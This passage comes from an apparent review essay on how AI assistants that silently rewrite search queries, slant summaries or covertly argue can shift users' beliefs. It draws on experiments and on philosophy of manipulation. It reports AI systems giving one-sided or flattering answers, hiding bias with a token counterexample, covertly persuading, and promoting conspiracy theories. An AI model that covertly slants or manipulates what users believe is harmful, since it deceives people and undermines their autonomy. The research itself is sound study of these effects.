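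The difference in beliefs also affected a real choice. In a laboratory, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Among those who searched for benefits, 52% picked the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. The stakes were low, and students chose immediately after reading about caffeine, but they had a reason to pick the drink they wanted because they would keep it.

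### Replacing the query in secret

In those studies, people knew which query they were using. Leung and Urminsky then built their own search page and told participants it was a test version of a search engine similar to Google. Each person named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then searched with a query they wrote themselves. Regardless of the query, the page showed Google's top ten results for either the item's "health benefits" or its "health risks".

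Among the 674 people included in the analysis, those who got results about benefits rated their item 4.30 on average, and those who got results about risks rated it 3.62. People formed different beliefs because of a query they had not written and did not know about.

The paper prints an effect size of d = 1.97 for this difference, which would make it larger than any in the table above. That can't be right. For two groups of about equal size, d follows from the t statistic and its degrees of freedom (df), which the paper also reports as 4.51 and 672:

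d ≈ 2t / √df = (2 × 4.51) / √672 ≈ 0.35

The same figures imply that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.96 points, so the authors probably printed the standard deviation instead of d. They seem to have made the same mistake when they repeated the analysis without people who wanted to confirm their beliefs. The printed value there is 1.93, but the correct one is again about 0.35. With a d of 0.35, about 64% of the benefits group would rate their item above the risks group's average.

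That is a third of the effect for caffeine in the earlier study. It is smaller partly because people rated different foods, ranging from ones most of them like to ones most of them distrust, which increases the spread of ratings and lowers d. But the gap itself was also smaller, at 0.68 points compared with 1.55. For some foods, a search for risks may not find much.

Three more experiments replaced people's results with broader ones. In the first, 333 people wrote their own queries about caffeine and health. Each person then saw results for their own query, a query about risks, a query about benefits, or "caffeine health risks and benefits". Beliefs were most positive among people who saw the results about benefits, followed by those who saw the balanced results. People who saw results for their own query ended up about as negative as those who saw the results about risks. So leaving a query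 unchanged doesn't guarantee balanced results, at least on a topic where people mostly search for what worries them.

Leung and Urminsky ran the second experiment, on age and thinking ability, while critics were questioning whether President Biden was too old for office. They left his name out to keep party loyalty from affecting the answers. In the third experiment, the page alternated between results for the person's own caffeine query and results for the balanced one. The table below also includes a chatbot experiment on age and thinking, in which the researchers changed the instructions for the answer rather than people's queries. The effect sizes come from the formula above.

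| What people unknowingly received | Participants | Average belief in each group | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results about a food's benefits or its risks | 674 | 4.30 and 3.62 | 0.35 |
| Balanced results on age and thinking, or results for their own query | 770 | 3.88 and 3.28 | 0.42 |
| Mixed results on caffeine, or results for their own query | 193 | 4.72 and 4.22 | 0.31 |
| A chatbot's balanced answer on age and thinking, or its most relevant one | 793 | 3.98 and 3.40 | 0.39 |

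Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of the food, caffeine or how thinking changes with age. All four effects are small to medium by the usual rule of thumb. The caffeine result in the third row is the weakest (p = 0.036), and a technical fault stopped that experiment before it reached its planned sample size.

In all of these experiments, people who got substituted material rated it about as useful and relevant as the others rated theirs. Leung and Urminsky take this as a sign that search engines could broaden results without annoying anyone. But a substitution that slanted the results would have been just as hard to spot from how useful they seemed, because nobody saw both the page they had asked for and the one they got. The lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that the ratings were equal, although the experiment on age, with 770 people, would probably have detected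 a difference of 0.2 or more.

An assistant's rewrite could have a smaller effect than these substitutions because the assistant usually keeps some of the person's words and often sends several queries, so the search may be less one-sided than one for risks alone. But the effect could also be larger, because the people in these experiments could see all ten results and decide which ones to trust, whereas an assistant makes that selection and the person reads its conclusions.

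### How much users can correct for themselves

A person who notices one-sided results could search again with different words. Leung and Urminsky had half of a group of 130 people run a second search about caffeine, but this did not weaken the link between their beliefs before and after searching. The correlation was 0.73 for people who searched twice and 0.58 for people who searched once, although this difference could easily be chance in such small groups.

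Thinking about the opposite query worked better. The researchers assigned 431 people to look up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them beforehand how their beliefs might differ if they used the other query. This roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. But the exercise requires people to know which query will be used, so they can't do it if an assistant rewrites their query without telling them.

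Even a balanced query leaves most of a person's prior belief in place. In another study, 751 people rated caffeine, wrote a query, searched with either their own query or the balanced one, and then rated it again. Each extra point on the first rating went with 0.64 extra points on the second among people who used their own query, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced one. The direction of people's queries accounted for only about 7% of the link between their first and second ratings (0.045 of the 0.64). Biased wording is therefore a minor reason why beliefs survive a search. People also remember what they knew before, and they may give more weight to the results they like.

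Many people say they would welcome broader results. Leung and Urminsky described a "Search Broadly" button to 101 people, and 84% were interested in using it. Actual use would probably be lower, because expressing interest in a hypothetical button takes no effort.

### Answers and summaries written by AI

The ChatGPT study in the first table used GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers without searching the web. Each participant read an answer to one of two opposite queries. The two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers included points from the other side. For example, the answer about caffeine's benefits included a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

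The statistics reported for caffeine are inconsistent. The paper reports an effect of d = 0.1 and also reports that all four effects were significant at p < 0.001. With about 193 people per topic, an effect of d = 0.1 would have a p-value of roughly 0.5, and reaching p < 0.001 would take an effect of nearly d = 0.5. Either the effect size or the p-value is wrong, so it is safest to rely on the other three topics.

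Leung and Urminsky also noticed that Microsoft's early AI version of Bing sometimes rewrote queries by itself. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". Both rewrites removed the user's slant, though the user hadn't asked for that. But Bing did not do this consistently. When the researchers tested its answers about caffeine on 296 people, opposite queries still produced different beliefs.

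AI can also introduce a slant after the search, when it summarizes the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some people also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they contained no new information.

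The summaries still moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they favoured (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but their detailed results support this only for the summaries about harms (effects of 0.21 and 0.23). The effects of the summaries about benefits were under 0.1 and could be due to chance.

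Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. People could not click on any of the results, which probably gave the summary more influence than it would have on a real page. But they could see all the opposing results next to it, a protection that an assistant's answer lacks.

### The same pages in a different order

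A rewritten query can return the same pages in a different order. Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested the effect of order alone in their 2015 paper on what they call the search engine manipulation effect. People searched the same 30 pages in different orders, then chose between Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the same candidates as in Epstein's later experiment on suggestions.

In the largest of these experiments, researchers split 2,100 Americans into three equal groups. Before searching, 45 to 48% of each group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70% preferred her in the group that saw pages favouring her first, 54% in the group with a neutral order and 33% in the group that saw pages favouring Abbott first. To make the bias less obvious, the researchers had put one page favouring the other candidate in third place. As in ordinary searches, people clicked most on the top results and spent most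 of their time on the first page.

Epstein and Robertson report this as a vote manipulation power of 37.1%, using the measure described earlier. Three laboratory experiments with 102 people each gave figures between 36.7% and 63.3%. These participants knew almost nothing about the candidates. The figure fell to 10.6% when the researchers ran a version during India's 2014 national election with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well. For this experiment, Zweig put the real shift at 2 to 4% of voters. She points out that it had no neutral group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

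She also traces the source of the paper's best-known claim, that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by 20% or more. The researchers removed 56 Indian participants who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which raised the figure from 10.6% to 19.8%. They reasoned that a search engine could learn to identify such people and avoid sending them biased results. But removing only those who moved in the opposite direction would make almost any form of persuasion look stronger.

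In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) later found the effect beyond elections. They used the same method with 1,137 Americans and three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of people holding the favoured opinion rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. The net gains were 13%, 15% and 10% of everyone who saw a biased order.

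The paper is presented as a close replication, but Epstein led both studies, and he and Li collected the data in March 2016, only months after the first paper appeared. They also excluded anyone who reported having strong beliefs about the topic. The results are good evidence that order can sway people who haven't made up their minds, but they don't show how it affects anyone else.

### When the query repeats a false story

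Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to look up a suspicious story before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, using articles that were mostly a day or two old. Six professional fact-checkers judged whether each article was true. Some participants rated the articles straight away, and others rated them after the researchers encouraged them to search online.

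In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false or misleading article by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In three further experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again, and the increases were 6.6 to 7.1 points. One of these took place three to six months after the articles were published, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and the effect was similar. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false.

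For the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their queries and Google's top ten results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. About 9% of the queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. This is partly because searching for a headline finds the article itself, but excluding the original article, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

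One of the articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that contained "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that contained "famine" without "engineered". Reliable news organisations had no reason to use the full phrase, so searches for it mostly found outlets that repeated the claim.

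Aslett and colleagues found that the increase in belief was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable sites (d = 0.29). People who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched (d = 0.01). The link between unreliable sites and belief is less certain than the overall effect of searching, because the researchers could not randomly assign who saw those sites.

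Rewriting a request might help here. If someone asks an assistant whether the engineered famine is real, a query that repeats "engineered famine" may serve them worse than one about food shortages. This is an inference from what people typed into Google, since Aslett and colleagues did not test assistants. The GPT-5.6 models in Xiao and Yu's experiment had a similar problem when they searched for the wrong name a user had suggested.

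Searching can also reduce false beliefs. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* describes an experiment on misinformation that also measured feelings towards South Korea and towards Zainichi Koreans, ethnic Koreans who live in Japan. Searching reduced false beliefs on average, whatever goal the researchers gave participants. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to search for one side, although their feelings towards Koreans got worse. The two sets of findings are compatible if reliable pages were easier to find on that subject than on a news story published the day before.

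### Who changes their mind, and whether they end up closer to the truth

Most of these experiments used topics on which people's beliefs are easy to change. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for many of their studies partly because beliefs about it are weakly held and both sides have reasonable arguments. They expect smaller effects on questions where people hold firm views.

The other experiments mostly support that expectation. In Epstein and Robertson's large American experiment, people who were more familiar with the candidates shifted half as much as the rest. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports that slanted AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, but less so among people who had already heard of it. Xu and colleagues' summaries about benefits were more persuasive to people who didn't know the topic, although familiarity made little difference to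 how persuasive the summaries about harms were.

The evidence conflicts on whether trust in AI makes people easier to influence. Xu and colleagues found that some of their summaries had more effect on people who trusted AI, but in the experiment on ranked-choice voting, trust in AI made people less susceptible. The two teams may have measured different kinds of trust, or one result may be due to chance.

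An assistant that favors the user's view does not always entrench it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered people and offered more arguments for what they were already inclined to do, yet on average the advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts the researchers had surveyed did not predict this. Perhaps even a lopsided list of arguments contains a few that the person had not thought of. Sharma and colleagues also found that people asked chatbots more one-sided questions, but their attitudes did not measurably change.

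All the belief experiments on queries, rankings and summaries described here measured beliefs soon after people finished reading, so they capture a first reaction. They also mostly measured how much beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. When opposite queries about nuclear energy push two groups apart, at least one group has probably moved further from the truth, but the ratings don't show which. In the experiments on age, balanced material gave people a more positive view of older people's thinking. Leung and Urminsky treat this as a gain because the view drew on a wider range of evidence, but they did not check which group's view was closer to the research on ageing.

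Broader results can also make people less accurate. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, which has a definite answer but is the subject of much misinformation. Broader results would dilute the falsehoods for someone who had searched for them, but introduce them to someone who hadn't. For a simple fact such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, broader results would only make the answer harder to find.

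Some of the change in beliefs is ordinary learning. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that people learned about as much about politics from talking to an AI system as from searching for themselves. But a knowledge test may not detect a slant in what people learned. If an assistant searched only for "caffeine health risks", a person could learn ten true facts about the dangers of caffeine, do well on a quiz about them, and still have a lopsided idea of whether to drink coffee.

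## Whether people notice, and whether the effects last

If an assistant looks up only the risks of caffeine, its answer may still seem normal to the user. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people who unknowingly received substituted results rated them about as useful as other people rated their own results. But usefulness ratings don't show whether anyone suspected a slant. A belief that changes right after reading may also change back within a week. Researchers have studied awareness and persistence mostly with voice assistants, writing tools and chatbots that argue a case, so their findings apply to rewritten queries only by analogy.

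### Slanted answers with an exception mixed in

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a computer gives people a direct answer alongside or instead of a list of links. It reports three experiments with 1,736 American voters, again using Australian elections.

In the largest study, 1,138 people used an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They chose one, four or six questions to ask it from a list of ten about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who competed to become prime minister in 2019. The slanted answers favoring each man were nearly identical, with the names swapped. For example, one group could hear that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and another could hear the reverse.

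In two of the groups, the second answer favoured the other candidate. Epstein used the same trick, which he calls a mask, to hide bias in his search experiments. The table covers only people who heard slanted answers. Its vote figures are calculated from Epstein's "vote manipulation power", the percentage rise in the favoured candidate's supporters, assuming an even split beforehand.

| Answers heard | People | Reported bias | Vote manipulation power | Votes out of 100 afterwards |
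|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 4.9% | 43.8% | 72 |
| Four, all slanted the same way | 153 | 23.5% | 59.5% | 80 |
| Four, with one exception | 156 | 5.1% | 59.2% | 80 |
| Six, all slanted the same way | 145 | 40.7% | 65.8% | 83 |
| Six, with one exception | 154 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 75 |

Epstein and colleagues describe awareness in the masked groups as close to zero, although it was between 5 and 7%. With four answers, the mask appears to have hidden the slant without reducing its effect on votes. But on an 11-point preference scale, the average shift fell from 2.4 points to 1.5 with four answers, and from 2.5 to 2.1 with six. Mixing in an exception therefore weakened the influence somewhat but reduced awareness far more.

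Part of that drop in awareness is reasonable, because someone who hears three answers for Morrison and one for Shorten has heard a less biased set. The measure also probably misses some people who noticed the slant but didn't mind it. To avoid suggesting bias, the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, then looked for words such as "bias" or "slanted" in their comments.

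An assistant can produce this kind of mask by accident, as ChatGPT did when it mentioned insomnia in its answer about caffeine's benefits. If a rewritten query returns mostly one-sided pages, the answer will often still contain a caveat or two, which could make it look balanced.

### When noticing helps

Noticing bias doesn't always protect people from it. In another of the experiments, 421 people researched Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard using slanted search results, and half of them also saw a slanted answer in a box above the results. In the group without the box, support for the candidate the results favoured rose by 68.8% among people who reported bias and by 39.5% among those who did not.

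The pattern reversed when the results were balanced and only the box was slanted. The box said outright that one candidate was better, yet only 23 of the 119 people who saw it reported bias. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 12.5% among those 23 and by 44.4% among the rest. With the voice assistant, people who noticed bias shifted much less than people who didn't after four slanted answers (21.7% and 75.0%), but the two groups shifted about equally after six.

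Epstein's explanation is that people learn to trust high-ranking results because the top result usually answers simple factual questions correctly. They therefore accept a slanted ranking even when they notice the slant, but they are more suspicious of a single answer. However, he could not randomly assign who noticed, and people who read more of the slanted pages would be more likely both to notice the slant and to be persuaded, which could produce the same pattern. If he is right, users who notice a slant in an assistant's answer may be able to discount it, though most of his participants did not notice the slant.

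People's beliefs about how a system works may affect whether they look for a slant. Epstein and colleagues argue that people resist influence when they can see a person behind it, such as an article's author, but treat computer output as objective. Participants in the Information Matters study of autocomplete were less trusting, since they wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion. When a system rewrites a query silently, even suspicious users don't see a suggestion they could question.

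### Suggestions in a person's own writing

Some of the best evidence on awareness comes from tools that suggest words as people write their own text, rather than search queries. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

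Several of the same researchers followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, a model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote without it.

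About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and shifted less than the people who got suggestions as they typed. New information therefore can't explain the whole effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote without them did not move. Most of those who saw slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

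The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help against misinformation.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI suggestions, offers a possible reason why they miss the AI's influence. When people adapt a suggestion to their own tone and experience, the AI's framing of the issue mixes with their own reasoning. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

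It is unclear how much of this applies to rewritten queries. Williams-Ceci lists several ways writing could change an opinion. People might adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the one-sided arguments easier to remember. The first two depend on people writing the slanted text themselves. The assistant writes a silent rewrite without the user, so only the last could work in the same way, through the pages the assistant finds. Accepting an autocomplete suggestion in a search box is closer to what these participants did, but a short query commits a person to much less than an essay does.

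Other warnings have worked better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures in conversations with a persuasive chatbot about 60 British policy issues. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on every issue, while a label had little effect. The estimate for each issue draws partly on results from the others, so the agreement across all 60 is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. The study also used issues on which AI had already proved persuasive.

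Corrections can help too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could increase or reduce belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. The corrections may have worked where the notice about writing suggestions did not because a correction can give people arguments for the other side, while a notice that a tool is biased gives them only a reason to doubt it.

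Costello and colleagues also found that people rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, when it promoted the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect slanted answers, whether the slant comes from the query or from the model.

### Three slanted exposures in a row

Epstein has suggested that repetition would make these effects stronger. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, tested this with 1,488 people. Participants went through three rounds of slanted material on an imitation of Google, Twitter or Alexa, and said after each round how they would vote. (In the Google experiment, a separate group did only one round.)

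The Google experiment used data from May 2016 and recruited Americans who had not yet decided between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The other experiments took place in 2024 and used Morrison and Shorten, whom participants had barely heard of. The table shows vote manipulation power after each round, always compared with participants' initial preferences.

| Imitation service | Candidates | First round | Second round | Third round | Reported bias |
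|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trump and Clinton | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 26.4% |
| Twitter | Morrison and Shorten | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 2.2% |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 19.8% |

If voters started evenly split, the favoured candidate would get about 61 votes in 100 based on the last Google figure, and 99 based on the last Alexa figure. In the Twitter experiment, hardly anyone mentioned bias. Each batch of 14 tweets contained only two slanted ones, both news alerts that made the same candidate look bad.

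The shifts grew over successive rounds, but each round also brought new pages, tweets or answers, so people were seeing more arguments for the same side, not just one argument repeated. The growth also slowed. In the Google experiment, the shift on an 11-point scale was 0.40 points after the first round, 0.58 after the second and 0.60 after the third.

All three rounds ran back to back. In the Google experiment they took an average of 19 minutes in total, which left participants no time to forget, read the news or talk to a friend. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not show how long the shifts last. They also did not preregister their methods, meaning they did not publish a plan before running the study.

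### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much longer experiment found that the effect barely built up over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot for everyday use. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation afterward.

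Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The larger shift is similar to the difference of 0.35 standard deviations that Leung and Urminsky found between people who were secretly given opposite slants.

The researchers conclude that experiments which assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the political danger, since no one has to have such a conversation outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, noting that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt dramatic predictions about AI and elections, but it is weaker evidence against a small, unnoticed slant,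 which would be hard to detect even if it existed.

### Why the two findings differ

One difference is what people already believed. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against an opinion that the user held, while most of Epstein's participants were choosing between politicians they knew nothing about. His own data show how much this matters, since the shifts for Trump and Clinton were less than a third as large as those for the Australians. (The imitation services differed too, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.)

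The amount of slanted material also differed. Epstein's participants had only one task, researching the candidates, and the slant affected nearly everything they saw or heard on Google and Alexa. A person using a chatbot for recipes and emails might mention economic policy only occasionally, and would also hear about it from other sources. The weak effect over eight weeks may therefore reflect limited exposure as well as resistance to covert arguments.

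The other likely reason is that persuasion by AI often fades with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of a conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again. An effect on charitable donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Some effects do last for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could strengthen them.

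A simple calculation shows why fading matters so much. Suppose each exposure moves a belief by an amount a, and a share r of the accumulated shift remains when the next exposure arrives. After many exposures, the total approaches

Total shift = a / (1 − r)

If 15% of the shift remains each time, roughly the share that remained in the experiment on conversations, the total never exceeds 1.18 times the effect of a single exposure. If 90% remains, the total can approach ten times that effect. Someone who asks about the same subject every day would keep more of the shift between exposures than someone who asks twice a year. The formula also assumes that every exposure has the same effect, so it overestimates the total if later exposures add less, as they did in Epstein's Google experiment.

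Effects build up most easily when exposures come in quick succession. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. But people rarely have firm opinions about a set of unfamiliar faces, and they don't usually ask an assistant the same kind of question hundreds of times in a row.

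### Where silent rewriting fits

Silent rewriting most resembles the eight-week trial because it is hidden, happens during everyday use, and can affect a belief only when the subject comes up. When a user already has a view on a political question, the small shift in that trial is probably a better guide than Epstein's results.

However, the trial's chatbot raised its arguments while people were using it for their own purposes, whereas people whose requests lead to a search usually want information on the subject of the search. They may therefore pay more attention to the answer. Many also ask about things they know little about, such as an unfamiliar medicine, which makes them more like the participants in Epstein's experiments.

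It also matters whether the slant stays in the same direction. The covert chatbot pushed each person the same way for eight weeks. A rewriter might search for the risks of caffeine one day and the benefits the next, so the effects would partly cancel out. If it copies the slant of the user's own requests, the direction would stay the same, but the answers would mostly support what the user already thought.

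None of the long-term experiments described here changed anyone's search queries, and the experiments that changed queries measured beliefs only soon afterwards. To test directly whether the effects last, researchers would need to rewrite people's searches for weeks, record how often each topic came up, and ask about their beliefs again some time after the rewriting stopped.

A brief effect is enough to influence some decisions, as it was when the Dutch students chose their energy drinks. Someone who asks an assistant for accounting software may buy it the same afternoon, and would still have it even if the belief that led to the purchase faded within a week.

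## When silent rewriting violates a user's autonomy

Experiments can show that rewriting a query changed someone's beliefs, but not whether it wronged them. Correcting a spelling mistake also changes which pages a person reads, and hardly anyone objects to it. Deciding which rewrites wrong the user requires a view of what people are entitled to control when they ask a question. Philosophers have studied this in relation to search suggestions and online manipulation, and much of what they say also applies to AI assistants.

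### Miller and Record on autocomplete

Miller and Record, who work in social epistemology, the philosophical study of the social side of knowledge, argue that autocomplete inevitably changes what people look into and what they come to believe. People who see the suggestions may swap their own words for one of them, or add words to rule one out. They may treat the list as the full range of options, or give up when no suggestions appear because they assume there is nothing to find. Some never run the search because a suggestion looks like the answer.

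Google once suggested "Ride" to people who typed "first woman in space". Sally Ride was the first American woman in space, but the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova flew before her. Some users followed the suggestion and researched the wrong person.

A search suggestion may affect people later even if they dismiss it. People often forget where they learned something, and a claim they had reason to doubt can become more convincing with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Someone might ignore a rumour in the search box and remember it a month later as something they read. Miller and Record draw on general research on memory and persuasion, not on tests of autocomplete. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong for any one search, but plausible across millions.

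They also credit autocomplete with saving time, helping poor spellers, clearing up ambiguous words and teaching people how to phrase a search. In one study they cite, it brought dyslexic users up to the level of everyone else, although in another it overloaded elderly users. It also shows people what others are wondering about, including things they rarely hear in public.

The harms fall on the person being searched for, who may suffer from a false rumour; the searcher, who may form skewed beliefs; and society, which loses out when prejudice leads people to distrust informants from certain groups. The harm to searchers can be subtle. American parents were 2.5 times as likely to ask Google whether a son was gifted as whether a daughter was, and twice as likely to ask whether a daughter was overweight as whether a son was. Suggestions based on those searches could give that worry to a parent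 who had never had it.

Miller and Record assign responsibility according to what each party can do in practice. Searchers don't know how their queries affect the suggestions other people see, and each has only a tiny influence. The algorithms of the time could not judge whether a phrase was harmful in context. The search company can monitor and remove suggestions, so it bears most of the responsibility. Miller and Record advise companies to remove suggestions that come from organised attacks, perpetuate damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, or link particular people with bad qualities.

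One reply to the charge that filtering autocomplete suggestions is censorship is that anyone can still type the full query and get the same results. Silent rewriting removes that option, because the system may change what the user typed. It is less harmful than autocomplete in one respect, because a query that nobody sees can't introduce a rumour to someone who was looking for something else. But the user also can't reject it.

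Miller and Record argue that once a check becomes practicable, people can usually be expected to make it. By this reasoning, companies that make assistants have more responsibility than search companies had. Users can't check a rewritten query that they aren't shown. Miller and Record excused search companies from policing individual searches because those companies could intervene only in the overall pattern, but a language model reads each request before rewriting it, so checking individual cases is now practicable.

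### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion and coercion are open, since we usually know when someone is arguing with us or threatening us. People who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they had misunderstood their own reasons for acting.

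Silent rewriting usually meets the covertness condition. Mohanadasan could find ChatGPT's queries only by reading data sent to his browser, which most users would not know how to do. It meets the other conditions much less often. Developers mostly train rewriters to find relevant pages, so a slant that develops during training is not intentional. A developer who found the slant and kept it because it increased sales would be much closer to manipulating people.

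Even an accidental slant can interfere with autonomy, which Susser and colleagues describe as deciding for reasons that one recognises and endorses as one's own. Someone might ask an open question about caffeine and decide to give up coffee because the assistant searched only for risks. Unaware that the search was one-sided, they would say they looked into it and the evidence was mostly bad. They would be mistaken about their own reasons whether or not anyone intended the slant.

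On a rival account, which Susser and colleagues trace to the philosopher Allen Wood, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not it is hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognises it. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are mostly failed attempts at manipulation, because people can take an influence into account once they know about it. The experiments on writing suggestions count against that reply, since warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect. Susser and colleagues also accept that telling people they are a target is not enough to protect them.

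The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about search. Suppose a company deliberately suggests "scandal" after a politician's name because people find negative words hard to resist. Users can see the suggestion, so it fits the hidden-influence account poorly, although they may not realise why it attracts them. It fits the rival account well. A secret rewrite that returns accurate but one-sided pages fits the hidden-influence account. It fits the rival account less clearly, because it gives users facts to reason about and so doesn't obviously bypass their reasoning, even though those facts are a skewed sample.

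*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a technology reduces autonomy. It is fair to demand such tests for claims about rewriting. Leung and Urminsky showed that secretly substituted results change beliefs, but they did not test whether people became less able to reflect on those beliefs. A direct test would show people how their query was rewritten and ask whether they accept the new version as a fair statement of what they wanted.

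### Librarians, secretaries and what people would accept

The best defence of silent rewriting is that people often let others choose their wording. Someone who asks a librarian for books about a bad back doesn't expect the librarian to type "bad back" into the catalogue. A manager who dictates a letter expects the secretary to fix the grammar without asking about every comma. Both are useful because they know things the other person doesn't, such as the catalogue's terms or the conventions of a business letter. An assistant that asked for approval of every query would be tiresome, and most people would soon approve queries without reading them.

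Keeping the person's own words isn't neutral either, since people sometimes slant their own queries, and a request typed in conversation may not work as a query. Susser and colleagues discuss a more general argument by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", small changes to how choices are presented that influence what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein argue that designers can't avoid influencing people, so they may as well do it for people's good.

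The comparison with human helpers also shows the limits of the permission to rewrite a query. A librarian who isn't sure what someone wants usually asks. A manager reads a letter drafted by a secretary before signing it, and would be furious if the secretary had changed the price. Miller and Record suggest that autocomplete may work more like a rumour mill than a reference librarian, because it repeats what is popular. An AI assistant is much closer to the librarian, but its users rarely see the rewritten query, so they can't check it as the manager checks the letter.

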